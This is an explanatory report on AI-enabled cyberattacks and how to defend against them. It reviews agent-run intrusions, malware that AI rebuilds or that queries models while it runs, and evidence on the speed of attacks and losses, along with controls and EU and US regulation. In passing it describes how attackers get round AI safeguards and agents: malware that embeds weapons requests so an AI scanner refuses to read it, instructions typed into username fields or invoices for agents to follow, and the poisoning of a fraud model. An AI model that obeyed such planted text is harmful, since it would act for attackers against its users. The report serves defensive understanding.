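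Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces these findings alongside a Google product for defending against automated attacks. Google therefore has a commercial reason to describe the findings dramatically, though this doesn't make them wrong.

Otto also reports that Google saw attackers use two other public frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. GTG-50020 and the hacktivist who attacked European political parties had also used public frameworks like PentAGI. Withdrawing one framework would therefore probably have little effect.

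### Malware that AI rebuilds when it is detected

Security software often recognises malware by its signature, a pattern of code that appears in a known malicious file. When a security company publishes a new signature, attackers have to change their program, which used to take time.

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that automated its phishing, also used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to detect any of its programs. If a program was detected, the agents changed its code, rebuilt it and retested it until the products no longer flagged it. They then put the new version on a temporary server, ready for use.

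The benefit to the attacker depends on how long each side takes. If a security company needs *D* hours to detect each new version and the attackers need *R* hours to replace it, they have a working program for a fraction

*D*/(*D* + *R*)

of the time. With *D* at 24 hours and *R* at 72, the program works 25% of the time. If agents reduce *R* to one hour, it works 96% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why Anthropic thinks automatic rebuilding could shift the cost of the contest from attackers to defenders. Anthropic adds that this is true "at least in theory".

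The method helps less against security software that monitors programs' behaviour. A rebuilt password stealer still has to open the browser's password store and send the contents somewhere, and Wexcombe's software could block that whatever the code looked like. Some of GTG-20006's programs partly got around this by stopping the victim's computer from receiving security updates.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. It also stole over 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the harm came from automatic rebuilding and how much came from phishing, stolen passwords and the group's other methods.

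In this case, the attackers used the model themselves, and it never ran on the victims' machines. Wexcombe would therefore see an unfamiliar program but no suspicious traffic to an AI company. The group was still exposed because it sent its code and plans to Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could read them, shut down the accounts and warn others.

### Malware that consults a model while it runs

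Other programs send requests to a model from the victim's device. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers' uses of AI include malware that queries language models during an attack.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google's researchers described in November 2025, is a Windows script that prompts Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. In principle, every copy could keep changing without its maker's help. But the script was an experiment. Parts of the code were inactive, and Google found that it couldn't yet compromise a victim's device or network.

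In February 2026, the security company ESET reported on PROMPTSPY, an Android program that lets an attacker view and control a phone. To avoid being closed, the program has to pin itself in the list of recent apps, but the right place to tap varies between phones. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap. This saves its developer the small but tedious job of writing separate instructions for each phone design. ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on its customers' phones and thought it might be only a demonstration.

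Malware that uses AI gains flexibility but depends on a service that somebody else controls. It usually needs an API key, and if the provider cancels the key, every copy that uses it loses its AI functions at once. Investigators who find the program can also read its prompts, which describe its purpose in ordinary language. The model may also return code that doesn't run.

The connection can also reveal the malware. If a cash machine or a payment server suddenly contacts a chatbot company, security staff have good reason to investigate. The same connection from an employee's laptop might look normal, since many people use AI at work. An attacker can avoid the outside connection by running an open-weight model, but capable models are large and need a powerful computer. Google suspects that one China-linked group got the computing power it needed by running such models in victims' cloud systems.

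SiliconANGLE reports that some malware from TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM thefts in March, contained requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thought the requests were probably meant to make an AI security scanner refuse to read the file and so miss the harmful code. A scanner can counter this by treating a refusal as a warning and sending the file to another check.

### Old weaknesses

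Sceptics can fairly point out that the agents mostly get in through problems that companies already know how to fix. Anthropic concedes that none of the attacks in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. Vapor Panda's agents used keys that one organisation hadn't changed since 2022 and VPN settings from a user's sent email. Hultquist, quoted by Mancini, also said that the attacks don't rely on "groundbreaking methods". Mandiant, which drew on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, still puts great weight on the human and organisational failures that let intruders in.

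This is a strong objection to the idea that AI has made ordinary security useless, but a weaker reason to ignore the agents, because they change which weaknesses are worth exploiting. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour needs 40 hours to break into a small lender through an old password, and the attack brings in $2,000 on average. It costs $4,000, so it isn't worth doing. If agents reduce the expert's time to two hours and cost $300 to run, exploiting the same password costs $500 and makes a profit of $1,500.

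### Invented results

AI has probably produced other unusable attack material besides GTG-1002's false passwords. On October 21, 2026, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

An agent's false results matter less when an attacker can easily check them. If an agent reports 100 working passwords and only 20 are real, a program can try them all in minutes and discard the 80 that fail. GTG-50020's framework retested its findings in this way before adding them to its report. An exploit is similarly easy to test, because it either gives access or fails. But failed attempts create traffic that a defender might notice, and they can lock accounts.

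An agent's false judgement is harder to catch, because no simple test can show whether a stolen document contains what a spy agency wants, or whether a company would rather pay a ransom than see its files published. This may partly explain why people still make those decisions themselves. Agents' invented results therefore limit their use more in espionage than in the bulk theft of credentials.

### Companies that report on their own products

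Most of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic sells the model that several of these attackers used, so a report of its misuse embarrasses the company but also advertises what the model can do. Google and CrowdStrike sell security products. CrowdStrike benefits especially from its account of an operator avoiding computers that run its software, even if the account is accurate.

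Outsiders can check some reports better than others. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 named no victims and gave no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for several groups. Press coverage adds little confirmation because articles such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mainly repeat the company's findings. The FBI's alert is stronger evidence, but it cites earlier reports for most of its figures.

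The companies also see different parts of an attack. Anthropic reads the requests to its models, Mandiant investigates victims' networks, and CrowdStrike obtained transcripts from an attacker's server. All three found agents doing most of the hands-on work in real intrusions while people supplied the goals, and they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. The claim that an attack involved no person at any stage has weaker support, because it relies on Google's analysis of one group's code and server.

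These reports can't show how common such intrusions are. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and describes them as not typical of misuse. Agents that run on an attacker's own computers may leave no record with any AI company, and a victim may see only that the intruder is fast, without being able to tell whether it is a person or an agent.

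## How much AI has changed the speed and volume of attacks

Reports on individual intrusions show that AI agents can do much of an attacker's work, but not how much AI has changed crime as a whole. That depends on four separate questions: whether attackers use AI, whether it makes each attack faster, whether it leads to more attacks, and whether it increases victims' losses. A gang could write all its malware with AI without finishing attacks sooner, attacking more companies or stealing more money.

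### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Many attackers use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared what each user asked Claude to do with the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Most of the users were preparing attacks, with 560 (67%) using Claude to develop malware and only 54 (6.5%) using it for lateral movement inside a victim's network.

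The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the help Claude gave, and the actual or possible harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so one zero makes the whole score zero. For example, if each factor runs from 0 to 1, a user who has built working malware but has no known victim might score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 by multiplying and 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6 out of 3 by adding. Adding keeps such users visible, but the score measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

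The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The shift was mostly from low to medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used an earlier version of the data, in which fewer than 1% of 793 accounts had a high or critical rating.

The rise in the share of banned accounts that are medium-risk doesn't show that crime increased, because it could come entirely from better detection. Suppose 300 medium-risk and 700 low-risk accounts misuse Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 100 medium-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones, so 33% of the banned accounts are medium-risk. In the second half, it catches 255 medium-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones, so the share rises to 56% even though the level of misuse hasn't changed.

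Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also studied only accounts with enough detail to classify, and had no data on attackers who used other companies' models or ran their own. Some of the change may still be real. In the second half, users asked for more help with tasks inside a network, such as listing its accounts, and less help with phishing.

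Verizon used the same data to test whether AI was giving attackers unusual methods. For each technique users had asked about, its analysts counted the known malicious programs that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. This test can't detect new techniques, because ATT&CK lists only known ones. But Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security company's own casework, also concludes that AI is speeding up familiar attacks and hasn't yet produced new types.

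### What criminals write on forums

Forum posts suggest that AI has changed ordinary cybercrime less than the banned accounts might imply. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. The researchers, from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled users mostly used it as other programmers do, to check for errors and look up code. Beginners got little out of it because they could already find ready-made scripts.

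The organisation of cybercrime helps explain this. Many criminals rent their tools from specialists and spend much of their time on administration, dealing with customers, and turning stolen money into cash. If a fraud takes 100 hours and ten of them are programming, a model that makes programming ten times as fast saves nine hours. Hughes and colleagues found larger effects in areas that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results and running social media bots, and in some romance scams.

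These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's. Guru and colleagues saw more low-skilled and mid-skilled users getting help with live operations, while the forum study found that AI had done little to lower the skill barrier. The samples may explain the difference. Anthropic's includes only people who used Claude enough to get banned, while the forums also include people who tried AI and gave up. But the forum study leaves out state-backed groups and serious organised crime, and successful criminals may have little reason to post their methods. The study also appeared in March 2026, four months before anyone could download the ARTEX attack framework.

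Model developers' safeguards seem to have had some effect. Hughes and colleagues found signs of this, and so did the security company ReliaQuest in a later report. Mitchell (2026) writes in *AI makes cybercrime faster, cheaper & harder to spot* that ReliaQuest found forum users complaining about the restrictions on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT. Some had switched to open-weight models, which they considered less capable but more predictable.

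### Breakout times

The most widely quoted measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, the time from first access to lateral movement. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which means breakout time fell by about 40%, from roughly 48 minutes.

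Breakout times were already falling before attackers had much help from AI. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports a fall of about 70% since 2021, which implies an average of about 97 minutes that year. From that level, the average fell by about 21% a year until 2024. At that rate, it would have been 38 minutes in 2025. It was actually 29 minutes, and AI may explain some or all of the difference.

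Stolen passwords could also explain part of the change. ASIS International reports that 82% of the attacks CrowdStrike detected in 2025 involved no malware. An intruder who logs in with a valid password may be able to reach the next machine without having to break in.

The average breakout time can fall even when no attacker gets faster. Suppose four intruders break out after 20, 29, 38 and 105 minutes, an average of 48. The next year, defenders stop anyone still on the first machine after an hour. The slowest intruder never breaks out and so has no breakout time, and the average of the other three is 29 minutes.

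Individual cases are better evidence that AI speeds up attacks, because investigators know that the attackers used it. The agents in Vapor Panda's campaign ran commands far faster than a person could. In a case Mitchell describes, attackers used AI to install web shells, small programs for controlling a web server, in 60 seconds. These cases show that AI makes some attacks faster, but not how much it has reduced the average attack time.

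### From patch to exploit

Attackers also need less time to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw. The best-known data series on this comes from Mandiant, which in 2024 published the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation.

| Period | Average time to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |

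The average time attackers took to start using a flaw halved before ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, could have made much difference. The steepest fall came in 2023, but figures for recent years tend to be too low at first because they don't yet include flaws that attackers start using years later.

More recent figures show the same trend. CrowdStrike reported that attackers exploited 42% more flaws before public disclosure in 2025 than in 2024. Verizon found that exploiting a flaw had become the most common way into a victim's systems, accounting for 31% of breaches, up from 20%.

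Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says AI is "accelerating attacks from months to hours". Verizon's analysts are more cautious in the full report, concluding that AI mainly helps attackers automate techniques that defenders already know how to detect. They discuss faster exploit development mostly as something that could change their findings in future.

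Slower patching could have produced much of the increase in Verizon's figures. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, up from 32 days a year earlier. The typical organisation also had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11. Without working any faster, an attacker who arrived 35 days after a company detected a flaw would usually have been too late in the first year but in time in the second.

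Attackers also keep using old flaws. Verizon found that attackers tried to exploit some flaws on the government list almost every day. About 80% of these had entered the public catalogue of flaws before 2024. AI can't have done much to speed up the first attacks on these, though it may help attackers find companies that still haven't patched them.

### Attacks and the groups behind them

It is harder to tell whether there are more attacks. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches, the most in any of its annual reports. But more organisations contributed data, and Verizon collected more information in bulk from large extortion campaigns, so the total is a poor measure of how much crime there was.

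The shares of different attacks also don't show how much AI has changed the volume of attacks. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods that users banned by Anthropic sought help with, yet it remained the starting point for 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. But phishing's share would also have stayed at 16% if breaches of every kind had doubled. Verizon's data also leave out most fraud against individuals, where AI-written messages may work better.

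CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries", but the headline of a CrowdStrike (2026) press release refers to "AI-enabled attacks". These are different measures. The first could include every attack by a group that has ever used AI, even if AI played no part in most of them.

A rise in attacks by AI-enabled groups can be good evidence that more groups are using AI without showing that attacks have increased overall. Suppose 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and a security company finds evidence of AI use in 18 of the groups one year and 34 the next. Attacks by AI-enabled groups rise 89%, from 180 to 340, but the total stays at 1,000.

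### The withdrawn ransomware figure

A working paper from MIT's Sloan business school made a more serious mistake of the same kind. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at Safe Security, a security company.

The authors linked 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in their records (80.8%) to groups they believed used AI. The 2,272 figure equals the total number of attacks by eight groups, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. The authors didn't check whether each attack involved AI.

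The evidence about the groups was weak too. For four groups, which together accounted for 1,707 attacks, the paper's list cites advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of these advisories mention AI. For a fifth group, Akira, with 314 attacks, the list cites a web page predicting that the group would use AI in 2025, which is after the period the paper covered. Without these five groups, the same method gives 251 attacks, or 9%. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that spread automatically, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

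MIT took the paper offline at the end of October 2025, after criticism from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others. MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, argued that incidents still start with stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has transformed ransomware, but it doesn't rule out that attackers use AI, which can help them steal passwords or exploit old flaws. With the MIT Sloan study shelved, the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI is unknown.

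### Reported losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints from the public about internet crime, mainly in the United States. The percentages in the table are calculated from the report's rounded totals.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
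| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, before criminals had easy access to powerful language models. AI may have contributed to the growth since then, but the yearly totals alone can't show whether it did. Part of the latest increase came from a 17% rise in the number of complaints. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* (2026) gives the 2024 number as 859,532. The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%.

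In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints as AI-related. It counted 22,364 of these, with $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total reported. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. Frauds in which criminals used a company's email or impersonated its staff accounted for only $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that type of crime. Sixteen of the complaints concerned ransomware, with no reported losses.

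The $893 million could be far too low, because it includes only complaints that mention AI, and the FBI notes that many victims don't realise a scammer used it. The figure for business fraud looks especially low compared with the $129 million that US prosecutors say one group stole by impersonating executives, although that scheme lasted more than a year and had victims in several countries.

The total could also include losses that AI didn't cause. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI, even if the scammers hadn't used it. And when scammers did use AI, the victim might have lost the same amount without it. The FBI has only one year of AI-related figures, which isn't enough to tell whether these losses are growing.

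### Comparisons that could isolate AI's effect

A better test would compare attackers who use AI with similar attackers who don't, over the same period. For breakout time, the calculation would be

effect of AI = (change for attackers who use AI) − (change for attackers who don't).

Suppose both groups averaged 48 minutes in 2024. In 2025 the AI users averaged 29 minutes and the others 38. The effect of AI would be

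(29 − 48) − (38 − 48) = −19 + 10 = −9 minutes.

Security companies could use their own cases to compare attackers who used AI with those who didn't, but they would often be unable to tell who had used it. Counting hidden AI users as non-users would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. The most capable attackers may also be the first to adopt AI, and if they would have become faster anyway, AI's effect would look larger than it is.

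An experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers could give professional security testers the same simulated network, randomly assign half of them to work with an AI model, and measure how long each person took. This would give a fair estimate of how much time the model saves. It wouldn't show how many criminals use AI that well, or how they would spend the time they saved.

Researchers could count attacks using honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. If they kept a large set of identical honeypots online for several years, changes in customers or reporting habits wouldn't affect the count. The honeypots usually wouldn't reveal whether an attacker had used AI. But a sharp rise in attacks on newly patched flaws, with no similar rise in attacks on old ones, would suggest that automated exploit-writing was having an effect.

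To estimate losses from AI-assisted crime, the FBI could have investigators check a random sample of complaints each year for signs of AI, whether or not the victim mentioned it. This would still miss AI use in frauds that left no evidence of how the criminal worked.

Any of these comparisons would also need more recent data. Verizon's incident data ends in October 2025, and the figures from CrowdStrike and the FBI cover 2025. Attackers began using ARTEX in the summer of 2026, so these statistics can't show how it and similar frameworks have changed the speed or number of attacks.

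## What organisations can do, and what the law requires of them

Wexcombe has to protect itself without knowing how often it will face attacks or which ones will succeed. Some measures are useful regardless, because they limit the damage from any successful attack.

### A simple model of losses

The expected loss from one kind of attack over a year is roughly

*L* = *N* × *p* × *s* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt makes the system start a harmful action, *s* the chance that nobody stops the action in time, and *d* the damage per action. Filters and better models reduce *p*, approvals reduce *s*, and spending limits reduce *d*.

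Suppose fraudsters send Wexcombe's invoice agent 500 malicious invoices a year and 1% of them work. Staff notice one false payment in five soon enough to recall it, so *s* is 0.8. If the agent could pay any amount without approval and the typical false invoice was for $30,000, the expected loss would be

500 × 0.01 × 0.8 × $30,000 = $120,000.

Under Wexcombe's actual rule, an employee must approve payments of $10,000 or more. Fraudsters who know this will bill $9,600, and the expected loss falls to $38,400. If the employee misses only 5% of false invoices, a $30,000 invoice is worth an average of $1,500 to the fraudsters before any recalls, so the smaller invoice pays better.

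The table compares four rules. The assumptions are that the agent handles 24,000 invoices a year, 2% of them for $10,000 or more and 15% for $2,000 or more, that each approval takes three minutes, and that staff time costs $40 an hour.

| Payments that need approval | Fraudsters' best invoice | Expected loss | Approval time | Loss plus staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $120,000 | None | $120,000 |
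| $10,000 or more | $9,600 | $38,400 | 24 hours | $39,360 |
| $2,000 or more | $1,900 | $7,600 | 180 hours | $14,800 |
| All | $30,000 | $6,000 | 1,200 hours | $54,000 |

Approving every payment prevents only $1,600 more fraud than the $2,000 rule and costs $40,800 more in staff time. The real result would probably be worse, because someone who approves 100 invoices a day will start to miss more than 5% of the false ones. The employee should also look at the original invoice and purchase order, since the attack may have affected the agent's summary.

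Approval also causes delay. If an employee clears the queue once a day, payments wait half a day on average. This hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but a customer paying by card needs an answer within seconds.

These figures are invented, and a real company would have little idea of *N* or *p*. It would have much more control over *d*. If the payment software limited the agent to $20,000 a day, Wexcombe could lose no more than that a day through the agent, even if half of all malicious invoices worked. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), a survey report from the accounting and consulting firm, similarly recommends passing an agent's output through a control that the agent can't influence when the outcome has to be correct every time.

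### An inventory of models and permissions

Wexcombe can't set limits on a system that its security staff don't know about. Kutscher (2026) writes in *New Mandiant AI security report* that Mandiant's consultants often found that organisations had no register of their AI applications. Wexcombe's register would list each system's model and version, its supplier, the data it learns from and reads, its tools and keys, and the person who can switch it off.

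Staff can then remove any permission that a system doesn't need. The document assistant, for example, needs to read contracts but not to change them or contact outside websites. In some of Mandiant's tests, the testers reached cloud resources they weren't supposed to access just by asking a chatbot to summarise an application log. Tighter network permissions would probably have prevented this. Kutscher adds that the most pressing problems mostly come from basic mistakes in how companies set up their systems, and rarely from new, AI-specific attacks.

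Someone also has to be responsible for the register, and companies disagree about who. In PwC's survey, 29% of chief executives and security and risk leaders named the technology department, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the security department.

### Test data and logs that outsiders can't influence

Before a retrained fraud scorer goes live, Wexcombe can test it on old payments whose outcomes investigators have confirmed. It should keep these payments where neither customers nor the retraining program can change them, and check the results for each type of payment separately. Suppose the test set has 2,000 frauds, 100 of them at gift-card sellers. If the new scorer misses 60 more gift-card frauds than the old one, the detection rate for gift cards falls by 60 percentage points, but the overall rate falls by only three, which might look like ordinary variation.

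Such a test can't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to be in the test set, and the set becomes outdated as fraudsters change their methods. One check before launch is therefore not enough. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST believes the proof supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously.

After an attack, logs let investigators work out what happened. For each action its agent takes, Wexcombe could record the model's version, its full input, the documents it retrieved, the tools it used and the person who approved the result. If the agent paid a false invoice, an investigator could find the hidden sentence in its input and search for the same wording in other invoices. A talk at a May workshop held by NIST (2026) also recommended recording a model's normal behaviour so that staff can tell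 when it changes.

The agent must not be able to edit its own logs. Wexcombe also needs its supplier to keep records and share them, because a theft like ShadowLeak takes place on the supplier's servers. The logs contain customers' letters and other confidential text, so Wexcombe has to protect them as carefully as the originals.

### Restoring a poisoned model

After an ordinary break-in, a company can disconnect the server, reinstall it from a backup made before the intrusion, fix the flaw and change the passwords. These steps work less well for a poisoned model.

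Suppose the gift-card gang starts making its harmless payments in March and Wexcombe notices the resulting frauds in June. The last clean scorer dates from the end of February. If Wexcombe kept a copy, it can switch back within minutes, but that scorer was not trained on the frauds of the past three months. The gang's payments are also still in the training data, so the next monthly retraining would bring the problem back. NHIMG, a trade site, also warns about retraining on data that still contains poisoned records.

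Wexcombe therefore has to remove the gang's payments first, which are hard to identify because they are real and correctly labelled. It might have to discard every gift-card payment from accounts opened since March, including those of honest customers. New passwords wouldn't help, since the gang never broke in.

Wexcombe can recover only if it has saved each month's model with its exact training records, code and test results. NHIMG also advises copying the suspect model and its data before changing anything, because investigators may need them. A company that rents a model can go back to an earlier version only if the supplier still offers it, so it should settle this in the contract.

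Restoring the model doesn't remove harmful text held elsewhere, such as in a document store or an assistant's saved memory. RockCyber, a consultancy, describes guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, that adapts incident response to such cases. The guidance keeps the standard stages, from preparation to the review afterwards, so companies don't need a separate process for AI.

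### Running the business without the model

Wexcombe still has to process payments while its scorer is switched off. If it handles 20,000 a day and an analyst can check one a minute, checking them all would take 42 analysts working eight-hour days. A realistic fallback would use a few fixed rules. The software might pass payments under $50, block large ones from new accounts, and send analysts only as many of the rest as they can check.

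These rules would miss some frauds and annoy some customers. But without a fallback, staff may keep a suspect model running because switching it off would stop the business. Wexcombe should practise switching to the rules while the scorer is working, when mistakes are easier to correct.

### Patching and responding to faster attacks

Many companies install patches on a fixed schedule. If a company patches every *T* days and attackers start using a flaw *e* days after the patch comes out, the company is exposed for an average of

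(*T* − *e*)²/2*T* days per flaw,

provided that *e* is less than *T* and patches come out at random times. With monthly patching and a five-day delay, which was Mandiant's average for 2023, the exposure is 10.4 days. Weekly patching reduces it to about seven hours. But if attackers need only one day, a company that patches weekly is exposed for 2.6 days.

Systems that anyone on the internet can reach therefore need urgent patches within hours. If staff can't install one that quickly, they can disconnect the system or block the vulnerable feature. Other systems can usually wait for the weekly round of patches. Installing patches quickly also carries risks, because a patch can break the software or, as with LiteLLM, contain malware. Staff can reduce the risk of breakage by trying the patch on one machine first, but this may not reveal hidden malware.

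Responses that wait for a person can also be too slow. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they compromised. Even with staff on duty all night, an alert that waited 15 minutes in a queue and took another 15 minutes to investigate would be handled too late. Software can disconnect a suspicious machine within seconds.

Most executives don't want to automate cyber defence fully. In PwC's survey, 22% would let AI agents take defensive actions without human approval, 38% would allow partial autonomy, and 36% preferred people to lead every action. More than half named the technology's reliability among their top three concerns.

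An attacker can also turn an automated defence against its owner. If Wexcombe's software locks any account after ten wrong passwords, someone with a list of usernames can lock out the whole staff. If it blocks any address that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker might get Wexcombe's payment processor blocked by faking such traffic from its address. If an AI agent reads the logs, an attacker can type instructions into a username field, which the agent might then follow.

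How much to automate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Software can disconnect a laptop on its own, because an employee would lose only an hour or two of work if it were wrong. A person should decide whether to disconnect the payment server, even at night, because doing so stops the business. Wexcombe could also let the software disconnect at most ten machines an hour without approval. This would limit the damage an attacker could do by tricking the software, but it would also slow the response to a real attack that spread quickly.

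### What executives say about readiness

PwC surveyed 3,934 executives in 71 countries from May to July 2026. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for, ahead of cloud-related threats (40%), breaches at other companies they rely on (34%) and ransomware (33%). Only 39% of security, risk and operations leaders had complete formal plans for keeping the business running through a cyber incident, and nearly a quarter weren't developing any, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026).

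The first result doesn't measure how well prepared anyone is. Markovic explains that respondents ranked their five largest gaps, so the answers only compare threats with one another. A company that had just started to study AI attacks might rank them higher than one that had never considered them. The results also can't show a trend, because PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights* reported each leader's top three rather than five.

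The figure for continuity plans is more concrete, but a survey can't show whether a plan would work. More than a third of respondents came from companies with revenues of at least $5 billion, so smaller companies like Wexcombe may be less prepared. PwC also sells security advice. A better measure would be how long a company takes to switch to an earlier model in an unannounced drill.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

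*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs.

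These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on July 8, postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that the Act covers through EU product-safety law. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

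There is also a grace period for systems already in use, which the law firm Cuatrecasas discusses in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules will generally apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly. It isn't clear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant change.

Even after 2027, Article 15 would probably not cover any of Wexcombe's three systems. The Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. It doesn't list assistants that search contracts or pay invoices as high-risk. Article 15 would cover a model that Wexcombe built to decide who gets a loan.

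The article also sets no numerical standard. A developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of security, but nobody has defined how many attacks a system may fail to stop. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

### NIS2 and DORA

Two other EU laws already apply to many businesses, whether or not they use AI. NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states implement through their own laws, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health care. These organisations must manage risks to their computer systems, which includes keeping backups, planning for incidents and checking suppliers' security. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller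 notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

DORA has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and many other financial businesses since January 2025, and takes priority over NIS2 where the two overlap. A company must make its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. It must also test its systems, keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and plan how it would replace the important suppliers. If Wexcombe were an EU bank, its register would have to include the supplier of its document assistant's model.

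Both laws can cover data poisoning without mentioning it, because the duties depend on the harm to a company's systems and services. The deadlines suit a ransomware attack, which the victim notices at once, but are harder to apply to a poisoned scorer, because Wexcombe might see only a rise in fraud for weeks before it suspected an attack.

### American guidance

NIST offers broader advice on AI security, but it is voluntary and much of it is unfinished. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, extends NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It warns that some weaknesses are hard to fix because they are inherent in the model or its training data. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, according to its *Cyber AI Profile* page.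 The consulting firm KPMG (2026) thinks regulators may use the profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care, so it could matter even though it is voluntary.

NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, published in November, on the views of the more than 400 people who attended the May workshop. It lists, among the questions that still need work, how to divide responsibility between a model's developers, the businesses that deploy it and its users. If a hidden instruction made Wexcombe's document assistant leak a customer's letter, Wexcombe would have to answer to the customer, but its supplier might have the only records of how the leak happened.
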